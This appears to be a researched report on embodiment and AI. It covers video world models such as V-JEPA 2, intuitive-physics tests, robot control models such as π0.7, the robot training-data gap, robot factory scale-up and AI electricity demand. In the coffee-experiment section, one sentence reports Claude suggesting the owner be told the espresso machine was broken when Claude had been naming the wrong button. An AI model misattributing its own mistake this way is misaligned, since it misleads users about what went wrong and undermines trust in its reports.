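Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks text is a poor source for AI to learn from. In an essay with the philosopher Jacob Browning, he called the common sense of language models "skin deep". He wants AI to have a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. A person reaching for a cup doesn't need to try every movement, because they can predict that some would knock it over. LeCun argues that AI should learn to make such predictions largely by watching, as people seem to do.

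Predicting a video pixel by pixel would waste much of the effort, because nobody can predict the exact position of every leaf on a tree. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped develop at Meta, predicts a more abstract description instead. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, cut each video into small patches and hide some of them. A network called the encoder turns the visible patches into lists of numbers, and a second network, the predictor, uses these to work out the lists for the hidden patches. Training reduces this error:

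$$\left\lVert P(\Delta, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \right\rVert_1$$

*E* is the encoder, *P* is the predictor, *x* is the video with patches missing, and *Δ* marks the positions of the missing patches. The target comes from *Ē*, a slowly changing copy of the encoder that receives the whole video, *y*. The double bars denote the sum of the sizes of the differences. The slow copy prevents the encoder from reducing the error to zero by giving every patch the same uninformative numbers, which it could do if training adjusted both sides of the comparison directly.

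The researchers trained an encoder with up to a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. It learned to predict what happens in a scene, but not the effects of its own actions. They therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. For each moment, the data included the position and angle of the robot's hand and how far its gripper was open. The predictor learned how the scene would change after a given movement. Its training data had no labels for what task the robot was attempting or whether it had succeeded.

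To move a cup, the system receives a photograph of the cup where it should end up. It tries out hundreds of possible movements in the world model and looks for the one with the lowest value of

$$\left\lVert P(a;\, s, z) - z_g \right\rVert_1$$

where *a* is the movement, *s* is the current position of the robot's hand, *z* is the encoded view from the camera and *z_g* is the encoded photograph. The robot makes the best movement it finds, takes another look and plans again. Each step takes about 16 seconds to plan.

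Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two labs that did not appear in its training data, with ten attempts per task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by copying recorded robot movements:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
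| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

Octo learned from over a million recorded robot movements, then trained further on the same collection that supplied V-JEPA 2's robot data. V-JEPA 2 used about 23,000 recorded movements. The two systems also choose movements differently, so the amount of video isn't the only possible explanation for the gap. But the result suggests that watching video can replace a lot of physical practice.

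The tasks were simple, and the researchers helped. They tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well, and for moving objects they supplied photographs of the intermediate steps. Longer plans are much harder because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially.

LeCun's argument is therefore mainly about the kind of data AI learns from. If he is right, models need video and a different way of learning from it, but robot data made up less than 0.01% of the total in this experiment.

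### IntPhys 2

A good world model should detect impossible events. Psychologists test this ability in babies by showing them events such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and babies tend to look longer at the impossible ones. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts this test for AI, using 1,416 computer-generated videos of about ten seconds each. The videos test whether a model can detect when objects stop existing while hidden, change shape, jump from one place to another or pass through each other.

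In one scene, a ball rolls down a path, sometimes with a brick in its way. The ball either rolls straight on, which is possible only without the brick, or changes direction, which is possible only with it. A model can't get the answers right by recognising the brick or the ball's movement alone, because each appears in both possible and impossible videos.

Three people rated each video, and the majority decided the human answer. Chatbots answered a question about whether the video was plausible. For models such as V-JEPA 2, the researchers measured how far each prediction was from what happened next, since an impossible event should produce a larger error. Guessing would score 50%:

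| | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out videos | Original IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.4% | 92.4% | – |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5% | 56.4% | 87.2% |
| V-JEPA (earlier version) | 53.8% | 54.7% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% | 56.1% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 53.2% | – |

The main-set scores overstate the models' performance, because they are the best from about a dozen settings. The original IntPhys used plain scenes, and V-JEPA's 98% there suggests that it had learned something about physics. The new videos have realistic lighting, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Bordes and colleagues suspect that short-term memory is part of the problem, since a model that has lost track of the brick can't detect that the ball has passed through it.

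Later studies looked for knowledge in video models that might not show in their predictions. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell possible videos from impossible ones using the model's internal numbers. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), every model scored between about 55% and 68%. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) found that scores depended heavily on the type of probe. V-JEPA 2 scored 41 with the simplest probe and 78 with one that could combine information across time. Shuffling the frames lowered the higher score by 24 points, so that score depended partly on the order of events. These probes learned from labelled examples, which the models in the original test did not have, so the results don't show that video models have nearly caught up with people.

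More video alone doesn't seem to be the solution. A baby awake for 12 hours a day has about 4,400 waking hours in its first year, less than a two-hundredth of the video V-JEPA 2 was trained on. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested whether the kind of video was the problem. They trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of recordings from cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, compared with 52% for V-JEPA 2 and 54% for a model trained on 128 hours of online tutorials.

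Su and colleagues suggest that children may learn physics by connecting their own movements with what they see. A child who pushes a cup off a table knows what made it fall, but a camera on the child's head records only the fall. This is the most direct argument in this section for learning through a body. Their experiment shows that these kinds of video were insufficient for this type of model, but they did not train a model on movement data, so they did not test whether action would have helped.

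### What models learn without a body

Models have acquired a lot of spatial knowledge from text and images. Chalmers describes experiments by the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick and others on how language models represent colours and directions. Models trained only on text arranged colours in almost the same way as models also trained on images. GPT-4 got similar results on standard exams with and without training on images, as one would expect if text carries most of the information the exams require.

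More recent models have improved quickly at spatial tasks. Khoja and Hiscott report that on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning on which people average 88.9%, GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 43.8% and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 70.8%. GPT-5 thus closed 60% of the gap with people in 15 months, without a body. On MindCube, a test of memory for spatial layouts, the score rose from 38.8% to 59.7%. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to improve results on IntPhys 2 as well. The chatbots in the original IntPhys 2 study date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores may be a poor guide to how well current ones would do.

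Models can know a lot about the world and still perceive it inaccurately. In *QuantiPhy*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) gave models more than 3,300 problems that combined video with text and asked for physical quantities. The models relied more on what they remembered from training than on the video. For example, a model might give the usual speed of a car instead of working out how fast the car in the video is going. Khoja and Hiscott note that top models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when they get a written description of each puzzle instead of the picture. Better vision might fix much of this, and a model can get visual input from a camera without having a robot body.

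### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had refined perception and movement over a very long time, so people find them effortless and don't notice how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning, in his view, is recent, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it.

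If the paradox holds, AI will master much office work before it can do a plumber's job. Models that finish days of programming work but struggle to make coffee fit this well. If anything, the paradox suggests that reasoning will not stall without a body, since on its account computers can acquire reasoning without first learning to move. Brooks started from much the same evolutionary history and recommended building the body first, but the history alone doesn't settle which order works for machines.

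How long ago a skill evolved is only a rough guide to how hard it will be for AI. Vision is far older than language, yet computers became good at recognising objects in photographs years before they could write a coherent essay. The amount of training data may explain the order better. The internet is full of text and labelled pictures, but contains few records of the forces and movements involved in fixing a pipe.

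### When a body would be a true constraint

If general AI is defined purely by cognitive ability, Harnad's problem would hold AI back only if the missing meaning made it perform worse. Brooks's argument doesn't establish a limit either, since models have learned to reason without first learning to act.

Embodiment would constrain cognitive general AI if some of the required abilities could be learned only by acting in the world, however much text and video a model had. Some cognitive definitions require physical understanding. In the ten-ability score, for example, Khoja and Hiscott count intuitive physics as part of visual processing. A model that never learned how hidden objects behave would fall short of the full score, even though the score doesn't require it to handle objects.

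The evidence for this strong claim is weak so far. Poor results on IntPhys 2 could come from short memory, poor perception or the design of the models, and models' spatial reasoning has improved quickly without bodies. Even if models need to learn by acting, they may not need much practice with real robots. V-JEPA 2 learned to move objects from less than 62 hours of robot video. Models can also practice in simulation, though they might learn the simulator's errors along with the physics.

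A fairly simple experiment could test the claim. Su and colleagues point to BabyView, a collection of children's head-camera videos with data on their head movements. Researchers could train one model on the video alone and another on the video and the movement data, then test both on IntPhys 2. A clear advantage for the second model would be evidence that models learn something from movement that they don't learn from video alone. But head movements are only a small part of what a child does, so a negative result would not rule out a benefit from pushing, grasping and dropping things.

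## Teaching robots and building enough of them

If general AI has to cook, nurse patients and wire houses, developers need models that can control a robot in places it has never been, and factories have to build the robots. The models are improving quickly despite a severe shortage of training data. Even if a perfect model appeared tomorrow, factories would need years to build enough robots.

### From camera image to motor command

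A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start with a model that already handles pictures and text, then train it on recordings of robots at work. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example from the company Physical Intelligence. About 4 billion of the model's roughly 5 billion weights come from Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, and 860 million belong to an "action expert" that produces the movements.

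Suppose someone tells the robot to clean the kitchen:

1. A planning model chooses the next step and writes it as text, such as "open the fridge door".
2. An image model can draw how the scene should look a few seconds later. The text doesn't specify how to grip the handle, but the picture can show it.
3. π0.7 receives the text, the drawn pictures, the positions of the robot's joints and views from up to four cameras, with up to six frames from each.
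4. The action expert calculates the next 50 commands, which cover one second of movement on a robot that takes 50 commands a second.
5. A simple controller drives the motors towards the commanded positions. After 15 or 25 commands, the robot switches to a new set based on newer images.

Calculating a set of commands takes 38 to 127 milliseconds, so the robot can correct its course two or three times a second. By comparison, V-JEPA 2 needed about 16 seconds to plan each step.

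During training, the model learns to make the recorded movements more probable:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta\left(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t\right)\right]$$

Here *a* is the series of commands the robot received in the recording, *o* is the recent camera images and joint positions, and *C* is everything in the prompt.

Recordings often show several good ways to do the same task. If half the recorded movements go around the left side of a glass and half go around the right, their average knocks the glass over. The action expert therefore starts with random numbers and adjusts them in five steps to form a plausible movement around one side or the other.

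The recordings also vary in quality, so π0.7's prompts include the speed of each attempt, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. In use, the prompt specifies a quality of 5 and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues tested these labels by training eight models on the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the laundry-folding recordings, or on all of them, each with and without labels. Adding worse recordings kept improving the models trained with labels but could make those trained without them worse.

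### Tests in unfamiliar rooms

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In 14 scenarios, the robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row, such as tidying objects away or wiping up a spill. It followed clearly more of them than the company's earlier models did. Across the whole study, success rates were often above 90% for tasks in the training data and between 60% and 80% for new tasks, or for familiar tasks on a new type of robot. The researchers acknowledge that they can't always tell which tasks are new because the training data is so large.

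The previous year's π0.5 also worked in homes it had never been in. Physical Intelligence tested it in three real kitchens and three real bedrooms, making ten attempts at each task, such as putting dishes in the sink. The company reports that in a separate test with familiar kinds of objects, π0.5 put the right object in the right place 83% of the time.

These rates are impressive for research but low for a household robot. A robot with an 80% chance of completing each job would complete five in a row only about a third of the time. At 99%, it would complete all five about 95% of the time.

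In one of the harder tests, π0.7 had to fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although all the laundry recordings it was trained on came from smaller, lighter robots. It succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced operators, who had never folded shirts with these arms either, made three attempts each by remote control and succeeded in 80.6%. With only 30 human attempts, the margin of error is about 14 points either way. Remote control also put the operators at a disadvantage, since most people fold shirts much more reliably with their own hands.

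π0.7 can also learn a task from spoken-style instructions, without new recordings of movements. To cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, which takes up to five minutes and was not a task in its robot data, a person told it each step in turn. The researchers then trained the planning model on those instructions, and the robot did the job alone about as well as it had with a coach. That is a limited form of learning on the job, though it still needs a training run.

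### How METR got two minutes for coffee

Making espresso is one of the tasks π0.7 does well, but the equipment and routine were in its training data, so this doesn't show that it could find the coffee in a stranger's kitchen. METR's post gives a two-minute figure for Claude 4.5 Sonnet without explaining how it was obtained.

The figure probably comes from *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, an informal experiment in which a blogger called Phil stood in for the robot, sending Claude photographs of a London flat and carrying out its instructions. Claude directed Phil to the wrong rooms, mistook cocoa for coffee and never found the kettle, but eventually produced a drinkable cup with water boiled in a saucepan.

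A commenter on the post counted three mistakes that Claude could not have recovered from without help: failing to find its way between rooms, confusing two burners on the stove and misidentifying something as milk. The commenter guessed that a person would need about seven minutes for the whole job. If mistakes occur at random at that rate, the chance of getting through *t* minutes of human work without one is:

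$$P(t) = e^{-3t/7}$$

This falls to one half at about 1.6 minutes. The 95% interval is wide, from 33 seconds to 8 minutes, because it is based on only three mistakes.

The two-minute figure therefore reflects one model's perception and planning in one flat. It is also out of date for the best models. Other commenters repeated the test in their own kitchens, and Gemini 3 Pro made no real mistakes. GPT-5.5 finished in six minutes with one doubtful instruction. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 did badly. At one point Claude suggested telling the owner that the espresso machine was broken, when Claude had been naming the wrong button. Some of these kitchens were easier to find than Phil's, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that perception and planning are no longer the main obstacle for some leading models.

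Phil did the physical handling, which is the hardest part for robots. Anthropic came closer to testing that part when it had Claude program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Claude got the robot behind the ball and into position to knock it back, but couldn't control the ball well enough to return it, because that requires noticing quickly when the ball goes off course and adjusting the next push. The human volunteers who reached this task also failed, but a researcher with more robotics experience succeeded.

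### The 100,000-year data gap

Robots learn slowly partly because vision-language-action models need video matched with the commands that moved the robot, and the internet has very little of it. Companies mostly record this data through teleoperation, in which a person repeatedly steers the robot through a task by remote control.

The roboticist Ken Goldberg writes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model. The largest dataset of the kind robots need contained about one year of data. At that rate of collection, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

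But the rate depends on how many robots are recording. Suppose 10,000 robots record for 16 hours a day:

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 16 \times 365}{8{,}760} \approx 6{,}700 \text{ years of data per year}$$

A year has 8,760 hours. Goldberg seems to count full 24-hour years, since he gives the data from his company's robots as 22 years in the editorial and as 200,000 hours in the announcement of an *MIT Robotics Seminar*. The fleet would close the gap in about 15 years, or in 1.5 years if it had 100,000 robots.

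The robots would be easy to get. Factories make about 570,000 robotic arms a year, so 10,000 is less than a week's output. Keeping them all in use by teleoperation would take about 28,000 people working 40 hours a week. At an assumed $20 an hour, the operators' wages for all 100,000 years of data would come to about $17.5 billion, regardless of the number of robots. That is a lot for a robotics company, but the largest technology firms spend more on data centres in a few months. Finding enough different homes, objects and tasks to record might be harder than paying the operators.

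Several collections are already much larger than the one-year dataset, though they differ in how useful they are to a robot:

| Data | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest robot dataset that Goldberg counted in 2025 | about 9,000 | 1 |
| Ambi Robotics' package-sorting robots | 200,000 | about 22 |
| Robot data behind GEN-0 | 270,000 | 31 |
| Video of people in HumanNet | 1 million | 114 |
| All of YouTube | about 300 million | 35,000 |
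| Text and images behind a large vision-language model | about 880 million | 100,000 |

The figure for GEN-0, a model from the start-up Generalist AI, comes from the investment firm Activant Capital, which relays the company's claims. If the figure is right, the gap was already about 3,200-fold by November 2025. *HumanNet* (2026) is a research collection of video.

Robots also probably don't need as much data as language models. π0.7 inherits much of its knowledge from Gemma 3, so it doesn't have to learn what a fridge is from robot recordings. π0.5 had only about 400 hours of data from the type of mobile robot that worked in the test homes, and V-JEPA 2 needed even less robot data for its simple tasks. Goldberg's comparison is therefore more useful for judging how scarce robot data is than for predicting when robots will be good enough.

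### Simulation, video and robots at work

Simulated robots can practise at almost any scale. Goldberg accepts that simulation works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but finds it unreliable for handling objects. When a gripper closes on a glass, the result depends on tiny deformations and surface friction that nobody can measure precisely. An error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop the glass.

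Video of people is plentiful and shows real physics. Goldberg's objection is that an ordinary video doesn't reveal the exact movements of the fingers in three dimensions, and he expects no solution soon. Researchers have partly avoided this problem by using first-person video in which software tracks the hands. *EgoScale* (2026) reports that a model's error in predicting hand movements, *L*, fell along an almost perfect line as the hours of such video, *D*, grew on a logarithmic scale:

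$$L = a - b \ln D$$

*a* and *b* are constants. Each doubling of the video reduces the error by the same amount, so a reduction that once took another 1,000 hours of video later takes another 10,000. More video also improved performance on real robots. This matters more than how closely the formula fits, because a model could become very good at predicting human hand movements without becoming useful to a robot.

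*EgoStudy* (2026) cites an experiment in which carefully selected human demonstrations were more useful for early training than an equal amount of robot data. But it also cites a finding that models learn more from human video when they have trained on varied robot data. Video probably can't replace robots altogether, both for this reason and because a gripper moves differently from a hand, however well the hand is tracked.

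The robot studies suggest that variety matters at least as much as quantity. When Physical Intelligence removed data from stationary robots in many other homes, π0.5's success rate with familiar kinds of objects fell from 83% to 57%. In another experiment, the model's performance generally rose as the number of places in its training data increased from 3 to 104. With 104 places, it did about as well in new homes as a model trained in those homes. Similarly, when Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of π0.7's data, performance on new tasks suffered much more than when they removed a random fifth.

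Companies report rapid gains from scale. According to Activant Capital, Generalist AI's GEN-1 averaged 99% success across several dexterous tasks in April 2026, compared with 64% for GEN-0, and folded 86 T-shirts in a row without help. If that run wasn't selected as the best of several, it would imply a true success rate of at least about 97%. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports 75% success on four difficult tasks with less than ten hours of data for each, compared with 40% for π0.5. The developers ran these tests themselves, on tasks they chose. A robot that needs ten hours of recordings for each new job is easy to adapt in a factory, but nobody could prepare it for everything that happens in a home.

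Goldberg's preferred solution is to put robots to work early and record what they do. Since general-purpose robots don't exist yet, he would start with narrow jobs and make the robots reliable by combining learned models with traditional engineering, such as calculating how an arm must bend to reach a point. His company, Ambi Robotics, did this with package sorting, and the data helped it move on to stacking. The robots still drop a package a few times an hour, and a person steps in. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach, but the data is almost free because customers pay for the work.

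Data from robots at work lacks variety. Twenty-two years of package sorting would teach a robot little about changing a bandage. Epoch AI describes current industrial robots as narrow, with one arm welding the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Deployed robots would also record many clumsy or failed attempts, though π0.7's quality labels help with that. π0.7's success with a new pair of arms suggests that recordings from today's robots will remain useful for different ones later. The most likely way to close the gap is to train robots on video of people and teleoperation until they are useful enough that customers want to buy them, then add data from the robots at work.

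### How fast factories could build robots

Robots can't spread as fast as software, which can reach millions of users in a day, because each robot has to be built in a factory. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. In their example, demand surges at the end of 2027 as a result, and human managers and workers run the expansion.

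| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Clearly achievable yearly rate, end of 2030 | Plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | – | – |
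| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | – | – |

Denain and Rivière distrust the six-month doubling time for humanoids because production started from almost nothing, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity, since the robots can't yet do much useful work. Manufacturers' plans are also an unreliable guide. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* notes that Agility Robotics has a factory that can build over 10,000 robots a year, but expected to ship only "hundreds" in 2025.

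To estimate how much a surge in demand would speed up robot production, Denain and Rivière looked at earlier emergencies. US fighter plane production was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year once the country mobilised. Growth in Soviet tank production rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold a year. In the cases they consider most comparable, the yearly growth factor rose to between 1.4 and 2.2 times its earlier level. Quadruped production already grows about 2.3-fold a year, so the same acceleration would raise that to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold, doubling production roughly every five to seven months.

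The range depends on which cases are included. US synthetic rubber production went from no growth to growing 4.65-fold a year, while production of small attack drones during the war in Ukraine sped up by only a fifth, and both fall outside the range. Robots that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than any of these products, so they might attract more investment, but wartime governments could also order car factories to build tanks.

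At these historical growth rates, humanoid production would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. The lower numbers in the table are based on what a manufacturer would need.

Building a new factory in China usually takes ten to twelve months, or six to nine with unlimited money. In most Western countries it takes more than two years, although converting an existing car plant can take as little as six months. Building capacity would therefore take up much of 2028. Producing 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, roughly 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them, which a large industry could manage.

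The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint. A motor spins fast but with little force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a leg. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation has six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers got every one. The supply of cameras, batteries and bearings is nowhere near limiting production.

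Making reducers doesn't require the clean rooms or extreme precision of chip-making, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold after a surge in demand, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. More dexterous hands would make this harder. Tesla's current Optimus design has about 50 motorised joints per hand, and if other makers follow it, the number of reducers per robot could triple. Better software might make such hands unnecessary for many jobs. π0.7, for example, folds shirts with simple two-fingered grippers.

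Even 10 million humanoids working day and night at human speed would put in only as many hours as 42 million people on 40-hour weeks, while billions of people do physical work. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* calculates that going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if production doubled annually, but predicts a shorter time because AI could manage the construction of factories and the first robots could help build more. Denain and Rivière leave this feedback out of their estimates. They expect it to matter only after the first few waves of production, because robots have to be built before they can help build factories.

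### Work that would wait for robots

A general AI without a body could take over computer work as fast as the supply of computing power allowed. It could also make better use of existing machines. Factories have millions of robotic arms that repeat one movement, and some could do more varied work with better software.

For many other jobs, AI could supply the knowledge while a person did the physical work, much as Phil did in the coffee experiment. A householder with a phone might repair a boiler under AI guidance. This would raise productivity without automating the work, so the number of people available would still limit how much got done. Nursing, cooking, plumbing, most building work and much of experimental science, where someone has to handle the samples, would remain in this category until there were enough capable robots.

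Power stations and data centres are partly in the same position. An AI could design them, order the parts, prepare permit applications and plan each day's work, but people would still have to pour the foundations, weld the pipes and pull the cables. If cognitive general AI and capable robots both arrived at the end of 2027, factories would probably not be making humanoids by the million until 2029 or 2030. Until then, any extra electricity for AI would have to come from plants that human crews had built.

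## How computing power turns into demand for electricity

How much electricity AI needs depends on how many operations developers want to run, how quickly they want the results, and how many operations their chips perform per unit of energy. A short formula links the three for a single training run, but estimates for a whole data centre or for all AI need more assumptions.

### The power needed for one training run

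The power *P* of a training run, in watts, is:

$$P = \frac{C}{T \times e} \times k$$

*C* is the number of operations and *T* is the length of the run in seconds. *e* is the number of useful operations per joule. A joule is the energy that one watt supplies in one second. *k* is the overhead for cooling and other equipment.

Take a run with 5×10²⁶ operations, as many as Grok 4's, that lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Suppose the developer uses Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a rack draws 132 kW and can do up to 3.6×10¹⁷ operations a second with 8-bit numbers. Chips in a training run often wait for data, so assume that they reach 30% of this speed. That gives about 8.2×10¹¹ useful operations per joule. Other computing equipment adds 10% to the power and cooling adds another 35%, so *k* is 1.1 × 1.35, or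 1.485:

$$P = \frac{5\times10^{26}}{8.64\times10^{6} \times 8.2\times10^{11}} \times 1.485 \approx 105 \text{ MW}$$

The developer would need about 540 racks, or 39,000 chips. xAI actually used at least 100,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips for Grok 4, at a site with a capacity of about 150 MW, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study Epoch AI prepared for the US energy research institute EPRI.

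Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Run of 5×10²⁶ operations | Power | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days, 8-bit numbers, 30% of top speed | 105 MW | 252 GWh |
| 200 days instead of 100 | 53 MW | 252 GWh |
| 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit | 210 MW | 504 GWh |
| 40% of top speed instead of 30% | 79 MW | 189 GWh |

A longer run needs fewer racks and so draws less power, but it uses the same total energy. Run length therefore matters a lot to a developer who can't get enough power in one place. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumes runs of two to nine months. In this example, a two-month run needs about 170 MW and a nine-month run about 38 MW.

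Lower precision saves energy as well as power. A chip can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, because each number takes up half the space. The saving may be smaller in practice because, EPRI warns, lower precision can make training less effective. Developers may also use the extra speed to train a bigger model instead of saving electricity.

### Why power grows more slowly than compute

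The same formula works for growth rates. If compute grows 4x a year, runs get 26% longer and chips do 40% more operations per joule, the power of a run grows by:

$$\frac{4}{1.26 \times 1.40} \approx 2.3 \text{ times a year}$$

This is close to the 2.2x a year that EPRI measured for the largest runs between 2018 and 2025.

The 40% figure for chips is on the high side. It comes from nine widely used AI chips, while a broader set of 47 improved by only 26% a year. Nvidia's B200 does 62% more operations per joule than the H100, which came out two years earlier, a gain of 27% a year.

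Training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate either, because a developer who waits for better chips and training methods can overtake one who started too early. Many recent runs lasted around 100 days. EPRI expects their length to grow only 10% to 20% a year, which would bring them to about 200 days by 2030.

For its forecast, EPRI assumes that training compute keeps growing about 4.2x a year and that efficiency improves 33% to 52% a year. The higher efficiency figure includes a one-time doubling, spread over five years, from a switch to 8-bit training. Under these assumptions, the power needed for a single training run grows 2.2x to 2.9x a year, with a central estimate of 2.6x. The trend line was at about 80 MW at the start of 2025, so a single run would need 4 to 16 GW in 2030.

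The top of that range is doubtful. It assumes that developers who can't make runs longer will build bigger clusters, but they might accept slower growth in compute instead. EPRI calls the higher growth rates less likely to be achievable, and it didn't model whether anyone could supply the power. But EPRI's compute figure may be too low. With Epoch AI's later estimate of 5x a year, the central growth rate for power would be about 3.1x instead of 2.6x.

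### Records at single sites

Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months, Epoch AI finds. The record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. As yearly growth, that is:

$$2^{12/7} \approx 3.3 \text{ for compute}, \qquad 2^{12/10} \approx 2.3 \text{ for power}$$

Computing capacity at the largest sites grows by a factor of 3.3 a year and their electrical power by a factor of 2.3, so they get roughly 40% more computing from each watt every year. Epoch AI also estimates that the efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year.

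But the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI estimates most sites' computing capacity from their power and the efficiency of the chips they probably use. The efficiency gain is therefore partly built into the estimates. The growth rate for compute is also uncertain, because it comes from only ten record-setting data points. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and dates of these points within their likely errors, most results fell between 2.3x and 5.1x a year.

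The performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* puts the doubling time for their power demand at 13 months. The leading one in January 2019 drew 13 MW, and the leading one in 2025 drew 280 MW.

One site can have the most power capacity while another has the most computing capacity, because some chips are more efficient than others. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site in New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first for power in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has about 946 MW but is the largest by computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

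These power figures cover only the computing equipment. To include cooling, Epoch AI by default multiplies them by about 1.2 for companies such as Amazon and Google and by 1.4 for most others. With those multipliers, Colossus 2 would need more power than New Carlisle, at about 1,320 MW compared with 1,240 MW. The estimates come largely from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about one in five is probably wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, so they are too uncertain to rank the top two reliably.

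Growth in the computing capacity of the largest AI site will probably pause. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, then a return to the trend as two much bigger sites open. The larger of them, Meta's Hyperion, should match the computing capacity of about 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. That is still somewhat below the roughly 5 million on the trend line, and large projects are more often late than early.

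Power demand at the largest data centre may also grow more slowly. The largest site on Epoch AI's list of projects, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. If nothing bigger opened before then, the largest data centre's power demand would take about 16 months to double instead of ten. A site not yet started could still surpass Fairwater, since developers now turn empty land into a working data centre in under two years.

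### One run, one site and all AI

The power of a training run, of a site and of all AI differ enormously, and the usual figures don't all count the same thing:

| | Recent value | Projection | What the recent value counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | about 150 MW (2025) | 1–2 GW by 2028, 4–16 GW by 2030 | Peak power of the site used, with cooling |
| One site | 1.04 GW (November 2026) | 2.3 GW in 2028 | Computing equipment only |
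| All AI worldwide | about 30 GW (end of 2025) | over 100 GW by 2030 | Every chip sold, at full load, with cooling |
| All AI in the United States | about 5 GW (2025) | 50–100 GW by 2030 | Half of an older worldwide estimate |

The power a data centre draws can differ from the power a training run uses, because a company may divide one data centre between several jobs or link several data centres for one run. When a run ends, the chips are too expensive to leave idle, so the company gives them other work and the data centre keeps drawing power.

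Epoch AI calculated the worldwide figure by multiplying the number of AI chips that the main manufacturers had sold by each chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networks and cooling. The result, about 30 GW, is close to New York State's peak demand. The estimate leaves out some small manufacturers, and Epoch AI extrapolated part of the sales for the last quarter of 2025.

Actual consumption is lower. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). That averages about 18 GW over the year. The average is below 30 GW partly because chips don't all run at full load and some were not yet installed, and partly because the 30 GW figure is for the end of a year of rapid growth.

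EPRI projected the totals for 2030 in several ways, each starting from 10 GW worldwide in 2025 with half of it in the United States:

| Assumption | Worldwide, 2030 | United States, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| The computing power of installed Nvidia chips keeps growing 2.3x a year, and efficiency 1.4x | 120 GW | 60 GW |
| AI chip production grows 70% a year | 140 GW | 70 GW |
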